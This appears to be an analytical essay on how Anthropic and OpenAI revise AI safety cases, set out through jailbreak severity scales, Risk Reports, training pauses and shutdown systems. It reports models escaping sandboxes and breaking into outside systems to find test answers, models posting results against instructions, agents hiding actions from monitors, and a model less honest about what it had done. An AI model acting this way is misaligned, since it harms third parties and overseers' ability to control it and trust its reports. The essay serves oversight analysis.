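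Anthropic blamed part of the confusion on the lack of any agreed way to describe how bad a jailbreak is. On 30 June it said that it was drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, and it published an early version in July. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. It combines four scores:

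- Capability gain: how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have.
- Breadth: how many different targets or kinds of attack it works on.
- Ease of weaponization: how little effort and skill it takes to turn the jailbreak into a working attack.
- Discoverability: how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique.

If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0. Otherwise, the sum of the scores sets a minimum level, which assessors can raise but not lower. They might raise it if a narrow jailbreak revealed one critical flaw in widely used software, or if the developer had no quick way to fix the problem.

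Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw before anyone else knew of it would have scored highly, but it would score zero today because every vulnerability scanner detects Log4Shell. Scores can also rise without any change to the model. A technique that a trusted researcher keeps secret gets zero for discoverability, but it gets the maximum if someone posts it online. A developer that uses the scale therefore has to rescore old jailbreaks when circumstances change.

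By Anthropic's account of Amazon's report, the jailbreak provided no capability gain and would score CJS-0. Techzine observes that Anthropic is trying to set rules for the whole industry. A company that designs a scale after an incident has an interest in how that incident scores. This is a good reason for outsiders to do the scoring, though it doesn't make the scale wrong.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, has since published version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* finds it strikingly similar to Anthropic's draft, but couldn't confirm whether Anthropic had helped to write it. The framework's four ratings, from zero to three, are broadly similar to those in the draft, and capability gain limits how high or low the final rating can be.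 The forum notes that a jailbreak rated zero may still be harmful, but that ordinary policies and security ratings should deal with it. The forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the framework before then.

A severity score can trigger action only if the developer has decided in advance what each level requires. Anthropic has promised to begin adding preliminary protections as soon as it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe class. Its example is one that attackers are already using to devastating effect on power grids or banks. By then the harm has begun, whereas the policies that Clymer and colleagues propose require the developer to act before the risk passes T.

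A developer could tie the scale to its safety case much earlier. It might log every CJS-0 finding and check whether its testers should have found it first. It could commit to rerunning the risk model within a day of a CJS-2 finding, and to restricting access after a CJS-3 finding until the new result was below T. If Anthropic and the government had agreed on such a rule before 9 June, they could still have disagreed about the score, but Anthropic would have known which score would require taking Fable offline.

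## Anthropic's reports every three to six months

Besides responding to jailbreaks as they appear, Anthropic reviews its models at fixed intervals. The intervals come from its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks first published in September 2023 and revised eight times since.

### From three months to six

Under the first version, Anthropic had to test its models for dangerous capabilities every three months. In October 2024 it admitted finishing the latest round three days late. Anthropic (2026) says the extra days let its teams draw out more of what the models could do. Even so, some tests left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk.

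The October 2024 version of the policy extended the interval. It called for a full assessment once a model had accumulated six months of improvements since its original training, or once its "effective compute" had grown fourfold. Effective compute multiplies the computing power used in training by gains in efficiency, so three times the computing power at three times the efficiency counts as ninefold growth. Anthropic said the three-month timetable had led its teams to prioritize frequent tests over thorough ones.

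That is a good reason, because a rushed test can make an inability argument look stronger than it is. But a longer interval needs a wider safety margin. The first policy set a sixfold buffer, meaning a model should stay below the danger threshold even after six times as much scaling. Testing after every fourfold increase would therefore happen before the buffer ran out. Anthropic conceded in 2024 that it couldn't predict such buffers confidently, and replaced the fixed number with informal estimates.

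A six-month interval can be too long if progress speeds up. Anthropic illustrates normal progress with ninefold growth in effective compute a year. At that rate, effective compute triples in six months, well within a sixfold buffer. If progress doubles in speed, effective compute grows 81-fold a year and ninefold in six months, which exceeds the buffer. The fourfold trigger would then require new tests after less than four months, while a calendar schedule would keep the interval at six.

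Anthropic may already be in this position. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimates Anthropic is improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If that estimate is right, the models now improve about as much in six months as they did in a year at the earlier rate. The current policy no longer has a trigger based on effective compute.

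### What the current policy requires

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, requires a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all models Anthropic offers publicly on a "coverage date" up to 30 days before publication. It also covers an internal model if the risks from misalignment or automated research could "significantly exceed" those of models in an earlier report. Any internal model Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research qualifies automatically.

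Two events oblige Anthropic to publish an analysis of a single model between reports:

| Event | Condition | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Public release | The model is "significantly more capable than" every model whose relevant risks Anthropic has publicly analysed | "When we publicly deploy" it |
| Internal use | The model "could pose risks related to high-stakes misalignment or automated R&D" that "significantly exceed" those of every model already analysed | "Within 30 days of determining" this |

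The relevant risks for a public release are misalignment, automated research, and chemical or biological weapons. Hacking isn't on the list, although it was why the government suspended Claude Fable 5 in June.

For internal models, the 30 days start when Anthropic concludes that the risk is higher, not when staff begin using the model. If Anthropic takes five weeks to reach that conclusion, the analysis can appear more than two months after that use begins.

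The comparison is also open to bio-creep, because each new model analyzed in a system card can become part of the baseline for the next one. The regular Risk Report limits this problem, because an overall assessment is due within six months regardless of how much each model differs from the last.

Once a Risk Report describes a protection, Anthropic must maintain it or record the change, usually in the next report. The reports therefore give readers a list of assumptions to check, though a lapse may not become public for months.

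The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, approve each report. They then send it to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the company's directors. Those two bodies must approve a report only when Anthropic's decision to proceed depends heavily on the argument that its models' marginal risk is low, meaning that they add little to the risk from other companies' models. Anthropic used the same kind of comparison to defend Fable 5.

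External review is required only if a report covers a "highly capable" model and the report's redactions prevent outsiders from judging its conclusions. A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the threshold for automating AI research. The trust can also request a review. Reviewers receive the report within a week of the board receiving it, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days.

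### One analysis for several models

The policy says that a developer might provide "a single analysis covering a broad category of models" instead of one for every release. Anthropic expects to group similar models in its own Risk Reports and justify the groupings.

This could save a lot of work. Suppose a full analysis takes a team six weeks and the company releases five models in six months. Analyzing each model separately would take the team 30 weeks, but six months has only 26.

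The misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) focuses on Mythos 5 and an unreleased model called Model 2, and covers all the other models in about one page. This approach suits inability arguments, because if the most capable models can't cause a certain harm, weaker ones probably can't either. It is less suitable for claims about how models tend to behave, because a weaker model may be more willing to break rules.

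The right grouping therefore depends on the claim. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share a model, so a test of what that model can do without safeguards applies to both, but a test of Fable 5's classifiers doesn't apply to Mythos 5.

Combining results can also hide a bad model. Suppose testers run 200 trials on each of five models. One model breaks a rule in eight trials and the others never do. The combined rate is 0.8%, which would meet a limit of 1%, but the bad model's rate is 4%. A light test of each model before grouping would help only if it included enough trials. With 50 trials, a model that breaks the rule 4% of the time has about a 13% chance of showing no failures.

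### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic has repeatedly rated the risk that a misaligned model will sabotage its work or otherwise contribute to a catastrophe. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated this risk "very low, but not fully negligible" for the models of summer 2025. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5 that November, it promised a similar report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable.

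Anthropic published its sabotage report for Opus 4.6 on 10 February 2026, five days after the model's release. Its policy at the time required an "affirmative case" once a model could automate entry-level AI research. The case had to identify the main risks from a model pursuing misaligned goals and explain how Anthropic had reduced them. Anthropic decided that Opus 4.6 hadn't reached the threshold, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective. It therefore wrote the report without waiting for the rule to apply, which was sensible when it was so unsure.

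The first full Risk Report, also from February, rated the risk "very low". In April, Anthropic rated the risk from a newer model "very low" but higher than before. Earlier versions of that model had been willing to take misaligned actions to finish difficult tasks, and in rare cases had actively obscured what they were doing.

The rating rose to "low" in the Risk Report of 14 August. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026), Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents. It had disclosed three incidents on 30 July, after the report's coverage date of 15 July but before publication.

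Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during hacking tests built by an outside partner. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. The models also ran without their usual cyber safeguards, as is normal in such tests.

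The July disclosures therefore helped change the rating. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) adds that Anthropic thought the existing arguments would probably still have supported "very low". Raising the rating anyway was reasonable, because an unexpected failure should reduce confidence in an argument even before anyone finds the faulty step.

Kelly and McDermid's method can help identify which claims the incidents affect. Of the eight main claims in Anthropic's August argument, the second is that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, and the fifth is that existing protections would probably prevent a catastrophe. The incidents challenge both, since models caused real intrusions and the isolation around them failed. They have less bearing on the first claim, that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, because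 a model can break into a computer without hiding the break-in from Anthropic.

Anthropic's explanation also changed. In Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin says the company told Congress that the incidents were best understood as a result of the misconfiguration, and later backed away from that claim. The misconfiguration explains how the models reached real computers, but not everything they did there. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blames poor operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Earlier system cards had described both faults.

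### Evidence already in the files

Anthropic found the first three incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts with an AI agent. Rep. Casar's office asked in a letter whether the company could confirm that there had been no others. There had been a fourth, in January 2026, involving an early version of Opus 4.6. The search had missed a set of transcripts, which staff found in August while collecting material for METR.

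So when Anthropic rated the risk "very low" in February, evidence against that rating was already in its files. More frequent reports wouldn't have helped unless someone had searched the right transcripts.

Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million flagged transcripts. The search found the four known incidents again and nothing else as serious. This is good evidence that there were not many similar cases, but finding four out of four is compatible with a detection rate as low as 47%, at 95% confidence. Staff also knew about those four when they designed the search.

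The August report disclosed a second long-running failure. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that for eleven months, until April 2026, the classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons didn't run on the platforms where contractors give feedback on models. *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT, adds that an internal setting had switched off both the blocking and the logging, and that about 50,000 contractors used the platforms. Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 search the conversations, and it flagged 1,197 as suspicious. A close reading of 62 found no clear malicious use.

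The February report hadn't considered these platforms as a source of risk. The gap wouldn't have prompted an off-cycle analysis, because both triggers concern a new or more dangerous model. An AI developer could do the equivalent of a nuclear reviewer's walk round the plant by sending harmless requests that should set off the classifiers through every route people use to reach a model. If Anthropic had done this weekly on the contractor platforms, the gap could have lasted a week instead of eleven months.

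### Reviews that arrive late

METR reviewed two sections of the August report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of the report for *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, and they describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted passages, but did neither. The review appeared on 20 October, 67 days after the Risk Report.

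METR had access to extensive private data for the section on automated research. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but METR thinks it plausible that the models had already crossed their early warning threshold. Such disagreements matter because Anthropic's own judgement of a model's abilities determines whether external review is required.

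METR published this second review on 5 November, 113 days after the coverage date and nine days before Anthropic could have issued its next report. A review this late can improve the next assessment but can't influence decisions the company has already made. Anthropic says it will try to have external reviews finished before the board considers a report. It has also begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's, who could raise objections much earlier.

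Mythos 5 reviewed the August report too. According to iXBT, it found the report mostly candid but objected that Anthropic had left out the most informative incident. Anthropic called the criticism fair and published it. The objection was useful, but a model can't provide independent assurance about its own trustworthiness.

### Version 3.0 as a reframing

Until February 2026, the RSP committed Anthropic not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, regardless of what its competitors did. Version 3.0, a complete rewrite, ended that unconditional commitment. The current policy separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic says of the recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

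The affirmative case changed in the same way. Making a "strong argument" that models won't carry out catastrophic sabotage is now a recommendation for the industry, which Anthropic expects to meet but does not guarantee. It does commit to describing in its Risk Reports its models' capabilities and behaviour, its monitoring, and the overall risk.

Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations. In the first, it has or will soon have a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close. In the second, every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument that the risk is contained, and Anthropic's protections are weaker than theirs. Outside these situations, it says it would "strongly consider" a pause.

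This was a reframing because it changed the standard of acceptable risk and widened the scope from one company's models to the whole industry. Anthropic argues that the danger depends on every developer. If a careful company stopped while others continued, it argues, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen". It also found fixed lists of safeguards for future models too rigid.

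Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* calls the rewritten policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". Anthropic can change it at any time, so outsiders have to trust the company, and Mowshowitz says the rewrite broke promises on which people had based important decisions. But in *Anthropic Risk Report*, he writes that he was wrong to doubt the Risk Reports, because Anthropic had revealed alarming information that it didn't have to disclose.

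Anthropic's argument about competition is a serious objection to an unconditional pause, but a weaker reason for dropping the affirmative case, because a company can write a safety argument while its competitors continue development. The timing also looks bad, since the rewrite came two weeks after Anthropic had said it was getting hard to rule out having reached the threshold for requiring an affirmative case. In practice, Risk Reports serve much of the same purpose and cover more models, but a bad one doesn't oblige Anthropic to stop.

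Anthropic also changed the policy between reports, issuing four more versions from April to July that revised the thresholds for automated research and novel weapons. Under the July wording, AI tools could speed up research dramatically without crossing the research threshold if other factors slowed it enough to keep overall progress constant. A conclusion that differs between the February and August reports may therefore reflect a change in the models or in the standard. Anthropic's published log of revisions lets readers check which.

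### Assessment before training and internal use

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) on 30 November. He still considers pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but thinks the industry must slow down enough to proceed safely. The first of his five principles for legislation would require companies to assess risk. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, they would assess alignment, monitoring and security whenever they began training a new frontier model, began using one internally or released one.

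For internal models, this would be a better trigger than the RSP's, because a company knows when it starts a training run and doesn't first have to decide whether the model is significantly more dangerous. The assessment at the start of training would have to rely on forecasts, though, and the company would need to revise it once it could test the finished model.

Anthropic has also introduced an experimental 14-day wait before a new model can help with research on its successor's capabilities, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days for much more capable models. Under the RSP, Anthropic has 30 days to publish its analysis of a riskier internal model. Even if Anthropic recognised the risk on the day training ended, the model could start working on its successor 16 days before the analysis was due.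 The August report describes an internal review before staff start using a model, but outsiders can't check that review in time.

Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. WPXI reports that no specific incident prompted the decision. Anthropic wanted time to improve security and alignment, and Amodei said it would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied by January.

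The delay weakens Anthropic's case for dropping its unilateral commitment, since the company slowed down without waiting for its competitors to do the same. It doesn't refute that case, because a six-week delay sets a company back far less than an open-ended pause. Amodei called six weeks substantial in an industry where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Diario TI notes that he presents these measures as experiments, not permanent commitments, so Anthropic can still decide whether to apply them to its next model.

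## OpenAI's safety reviews at each stage after the Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's rules for revision depend mainly on events, while Anthropic's depend largely on dates. OpenAI requires new safety documents for a model that might cross a danger threshold and for an older model that it deploys in a significantly different way. In July 2026, unreleased OpenAI models broke into another company's systems. Since then, OpenAI has paused training twice and begun to require safety cases for research that the public never sees.

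### The rules before the incident

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks three kinds of dangerous capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds. A model with High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and one with Critical capability could open new ones. OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before it deploys a High model. For a Critical model, it also needs them during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model.

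OpenAI splits the safety argument between two documents. A Capabilities Report assesses whether a model has crossed a threshold, and a Safeguards Report describes the protections and the evidence that they work. The Safety Advisory Group, a team of senior staff, reviews both and advises the company's leaders, who make the decision.

The framework applies to any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a threshold, unless an existing Safeguards Report already deals with the risk. It gives these examples:

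- a frontier model that OpenAI plans to release
- an agent that substantially advances the frontier of capability, even if only employees use it
- a significant change in an existing model's deployment conditions, such as letting customers fine-tune it, publishing its weights or adding major features, if the old reports no longer reasonably apply
- a small update, or a smaller model trained to copy a larger one, that turns out to be unexpectedly capable

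The third example would cover the coding agent that gained internet access with no change to its weights. But OpenAI decides whether the old reports still "reasonably" apply, and the product team that wants the new feature may be the first to judge this. The fourth is hard to apply in practice because nobody knows that a small update is unexpectedly capable until someone tests it. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes automated tests that can keep up with frequent releases, and slower expert studies that check whether those tests measure the right things.

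The standard of acceptable risk can also change. If a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It promises first to confirm that the situation has changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, from the critical newsletter ailabwatch, calls the 2025 version clearer than its predecessor but objects that it doesn't specify how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work. This is a serious gap when a safety case has to be revised, because if the original report never stated a required level of confidence, nobody can show that the evidence no longer meets it after a new finding.

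OpenAI has since begun rewriting its framework again. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company announced the rewrite on 18 August because its models were approaching or reaching the framework's Critical thresholds. OpenAI was still using those thresholds on 1 September, when it designated GPT-6 Astra its first Critical model for cybersecurity.

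### What the Hugging Face incident disproved

In July, OpenAI was running hacking tests on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, both without their usual guardrails. The models were supposed to stay in a sandbox, an environment isolated from outside systems. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* reports that the models escaped and broke into a Hugging Face database that held the answers to the test. METR, which investigated the attack, thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test's scorer worked.

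The case for running such a test is usually just that the models can't leave the sandbox, so nothing they do inside it can hurt anyone else. The same deduction supported the invented coding agent's claim about secrecy, and here too it failed completely once its premise was false.

The incident also undermined the assumption that OpenAI could assess the agents one at a time. METR reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. A test of what one agent can do in an hour gives little idea of what hundreds can do together, so the system boundary should have included the whole group.

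OpenAI also had more than 30 hours to stop the agents between their escape and the break-in at Hugging Face, but nobody did. So any argument that staff would notice an escape before it did harm failed too.

The framework's thresholds were also too high for this kind of accident. They required safeguards during development only for Critical models, and in July OpenAI had not yet designated any model Critical. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher quoted by Transformer, compared the incident to a new aircraft falling on people below during a test flight. Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in the test and was not a customer using the model that attacked it.

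The day before it announced its part in the attack, OpenAI had disclosed a smaller failure by an unreleased model that could work on hard problems for long periods. The Indian Express' *OpenAI briefly hit pause on a powerful AI model* reports that researchers told this model to post its benchmark results only on Slack, but it posted them publicly on GitHub. OpenAI withdrew employees' access, wrote new tests based on what the model had done, retrained it, and added a monitor that assesses whole sessions instead of single actions before restoring access.

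OpenAI credited the limited, monitored deployment with revealing problems that its earlier tests had missed. That is a fair argument for releasing a model in stages as long as the first failure is small, but Hugging Face's first sign of a problem was a real break-in.

### The August pause

On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning (RL) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In RL, a model attempts tasks, and training strengthens behaviour that earns a high score. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for tightening the company's safeguards: the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that Astra might reach the Critical threshold.

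The company had also stopped running frontier models in its research clusters on jobs that could execute code or use tools capable of reaching the internet. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), it then built a more restricted way to execute code and assessed jobs individually before letting them resume. A significant number of jobs had to wait until staff could move them to upgraded environments. Kelly and McDermid's method follows the same cautious order, in which everything is challenged first and each element is then cleared.

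OpenAI kept its largest planned RL run on hold for longer, saying it would first use smaller runs and tests to study the model's behaviour, check the safeguards and collect more evidence of alignment. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says the large run restarted on 28 August. Small runs are a sensible place to look for faults, but a clean result from one gives only limited support for a large run if new behaviour can emerge with scale. OpenAI has itself described the "emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability" as an obstacle to rigorous safety cases.

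Under the new monitoring rules, OpenAI aimed to alert staff within 30 minutes after a possible violation surfaced. For a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff had another 30 minutes to establish that it was a false alarm. If they couldn't, they were expected to pause the activity. The rules covered all RL training and tests that gave tools to models at least as capable as Sol. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring added 20% to the computing used to run the models it covered.

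This is a good trigger because doubt is enough to pause a run. If staff had to prove a violation before stopping a run, the model could keep working for hours after an ambiguous alert.

### The September incident and second pause

On 20 September, 23 days after the largest run restarted, a research model in training used a configuration error to gain limited internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person started reviewing the alert three minutes later.

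The response was much slower. Under the August rule, staff should have paused the run within about 45 minutes of the breach unless they could show that the alert was false. OpenAI had expected the run to stop automatically, but it didn't, and staff were confused about whether it should. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* says staff shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later.

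Detection and response should therefore be separate claims in a safety case. If the only claim had been that "monitoring will contain an escape", a reviewer might have counted the 15-minute alert as a success. With two claims, the reviewer could keep the evidence about detection and reopen the argument about who stops a run, how, and on what authority.

OpenAI then paused training, testing and other use with tools for its most capable models. The Associated Press reported that the company would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. This condition is vaguer than the August one, which specified the kinds of evidence OpenAI wanted. Outsiders can't tell whether a company has become confident because the evidence has improved or because the delay has become expensive.

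OpenAI resumed training on 1 October after an 11-day pause, but didn't announce this until 23 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI's account of the intervening work. OpenAI had teams of AI agents attack its research environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and badly configured services, escaped from sandboxes and reached the live internet. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses and tightened its network restrictions. It said it had found no easy way for agents to get online while hiding their activity from its monitors.

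That is a much weaker claim than "the models can't reach the internet". It allows for a difficult route that the monitors would miss and an easy route that they would detect. The easy route is safe only if someone then stops the model in time, and that step had failed on 20 September. OpenAI had improved its shutdown systems before it restarted, but a reader would need to know how fast those systems now worked to judge whether the weaker claim was enough.

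Finding and fixing many flaws also doesn't show how many are left. OpenAI could estimate this by giving the same environment to two red teams that don't share results. Suppose one team finds 12 flaws, the other finds 10, and 6 appear on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's flaws, which suggests that it finds about half of all flaws. Its 10 flaws would then be about half of the total, so there are about 20. The teams have found 16 between them, leaving about four. The estimate will be too low if some flaws are hard for both teams to find, which is likely when both use the same model. Even so, an estimate of no more than one remaining flaw would be a clearer condition for resuming than confidence.

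Some of the flaws were outside OpenAI's control. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* reports that the agents found one in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. Brotli's developers had corrected the cause in February, before anyone knew that it was a security problem, but hadn't released a new version. A containment argument therefore depends on software that the company didn't write, and the argument's list of assumptions should record the versions in use.

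OpenAI also reviewed its models' earlier activity, as Anthropic did after its own incidents. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

### Safety cases for training

On 29 September, two days before training resumed, OpenAI published initial guidelines for safety cases in frontier RL training. The first part concerns alignment training, which aims to make the model behave as intended. RL can instead teach unintended behaviour when a task rewards cheating. For example, if a model can pass a coding test by editing the test, training will make it more likely to edit tests. OpenAI recommends that people and AI agents check training tasks for such loopholes, and that developers adjust automatic graders to penalise exploits.

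According to The Indian Express, developers should also measure how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and set levels at which this blocks further progress. The graders shouldn't see the model's written reasoning, because if they rewarded reasoning that looked innocent, the model could learn to hide its intentions from the people and systems that monitor it.

To test containment, OpenAI recommends first doing a safety analysis, then using partly trained versions of the frontier model to attack the sandbox and every service the model could reach during training. This means that containment evidence goes out of date during a training run. A sandbox that contained the model in week two may not contain the more capable version in week eight, even if the sandbox hasn't changed.

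The monitoring guidelines call for a live system that misses as few violations as possible, even if it raises more false alarms. *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, adds that a run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. The run on 20 September continued after a person acknowledged the alert, so this rule alone wouldn't have stopped it, and the August rule about alerts that staff can't explain is still necessary.

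Several senior leaders, including the head of research or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, should review each safety case, and any of them should be able to veto the run. The leaders responsible for a run should also be accountable for its safety case in their performance reviews. This gives the people who want to start training a personal reason to find faults in the argument. It could also give them a reason to play down an incident afterwards, so it is important to follow the recommendation to store agent transcripts in a form that nobody can alter.

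After an incident, developers should find its cause and escalate their response according to the incident's severity. They should also be able to trace every way they have used a misaligned model, such as generating training data or grading other models' work. Suppose model A graded the exercises used to train models B and C, and staff later discover that A gave high marks to answers that concealed errors. The safety cases for B and C are then in doubt, although neither model has done anything wrong. An engineer who traced only the links within A's safety case would miss this problem.

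The guidelines cover only RL training, not internal or external deployment. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

Mowshowitz praised the guidelines as far better than existing practice, but doubted that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He also wanted developers to count an incident whenever a model intends or attempts something harmful, even if a safeguard stops it. This would give them much more evidence. If safeguards block 99 attempts in 100, a developer that records only the successful ones may conclude that the model rarely tries.

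### Linking each job to its safety case

*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that by November OpenAI required every research job in which a model acts as an agent to be linked to an approved safety case. This seems like quick progress, since safety cases had been an aspiration six weeks earlier. The approved documents may be closer to a structured set of checks than to the complete arguments used in older industries, since OpenAI had said it was still working out how to write such arguments.

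The requirement came with a shutdown system called Control Room. Each job receives an identification number, and the software that runs the model checks with Control Room whether the job may continue before producing more output. If staff or a monitor cancels the job, the model stops within 35 seconds. The job can't override the cancellation because the software that runs the model enforces it. If Control Room breaks down, every job loses permission to continue.

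This could stop a system from running after the argument for its safety has failed, which paper safety cases have never been able to do. If a red team breaks a sandbox, OpenAI could look up all the jobs whose safety cases rely on it and cancel them within hours. To do so, it would need to record those dependencies in a searchable form, but the published descriptions mention only the link between a job and its safety case.

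Control Room by itself wouldn't have removed the main delay on 20 September, when staff were unsure whether to stop the job. The 35 seconds begin only once a person or an automatic monitor decides to stop it. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that OpenAI hasn't published independent test results, or figures for how often it has used the system and how often the alarm was false.

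### Three stages with different protections

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, extends the approach from training to release. A model has to pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage. The protections that matter most also change:

| Stage | What the model can do | What the argument mainly relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Work in a sandbox without live internet access | Sandboxing and monitoring, because its alignment is uncertain |
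| Internal deployment | Do practical work for OpenAI's employees | Alignment, controls on the surrounding system, and monitoring |
| External deployment | Work for outside people and organisations, for example on their own computers | Increasingly on alignment and controls on the surrounding system |

During research, monitors should automatically stop a job if they detect that a model has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Once the model is deployed internally, employees can give it access to the internet, Slack, code and company infrastructure. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* lists what OpenAI then watches for, including attempts to bypass security or send sensitive information to unauthorised destinations.

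The move from research to internal deployment is therefore a reframing. Much of the research argument relied on the statement "this model has no live internet access", which becomes false on the first day of internal use. Reviewers then need evidence about how the model behaves when it has real access. A clean training record doesn't provide this, because a model that never had access to Slack has had no chance to leak anything through it. OpenAI can get some of the evidence from tests in a simulated office, but a model that recognises the simulation may behave better there than in real use.

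OpenAI describes the overlapping protections as defence in depth, meaning that if one fails, others can prevent or limit the harm. This helps less if the protections tend to fail together. Suppose a sandbox has a 1% chance of failing during a run, and the monitor misses 5% of escapes. If the failures are independent, the chance of an unnoticed escape is 0.05%. If the same flaw that opens the sandbox also lets the model hide from the monitor, the chance could be close to 1%, nearly 20 times as high.

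In a pilot review from 21 July to 11 August, the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research found a flaw that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. They also found a possible way for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to evade its restrictions and act with all the permissions of the person using it. OpenAI said it had patched the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the reviewers hadn't verified the repairs.

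OpenAI has some evidence that its monitoring has improved. It replayed the recorded activity from July through its new system, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the point where the agents escaped. The replay shows that the new monitors can recognise the old attack, but OpenAI built them after studying that attack, and the recorded agents couldn't respond to being watched. The alert on 20 September is better evidence, because nobody had planned that incident.

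OpenAI reviews itself, whereas ONR can stop a British nuclear operator between stages. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board "may" review and oversee the decisions. A review before each advance could miss changes within a stage, such as giving an internal model access to the payroll system three months after employees start using the model. The Preparedness Framework's rule on changed deployments should cover such a change if it is significant, so OpenAI needs both that rule and the stage reviews.

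### Why GPT-6.1 Astra couldn't inherit its predecessor's case

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. On 28 September, the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had scrapped the release of the model's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. Mowshowitz quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as telling the newspaper that GPT-6.1 was less honest than GPT-6 about which actions it had taken. Jain said it was also more likely to continue with a task without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe.

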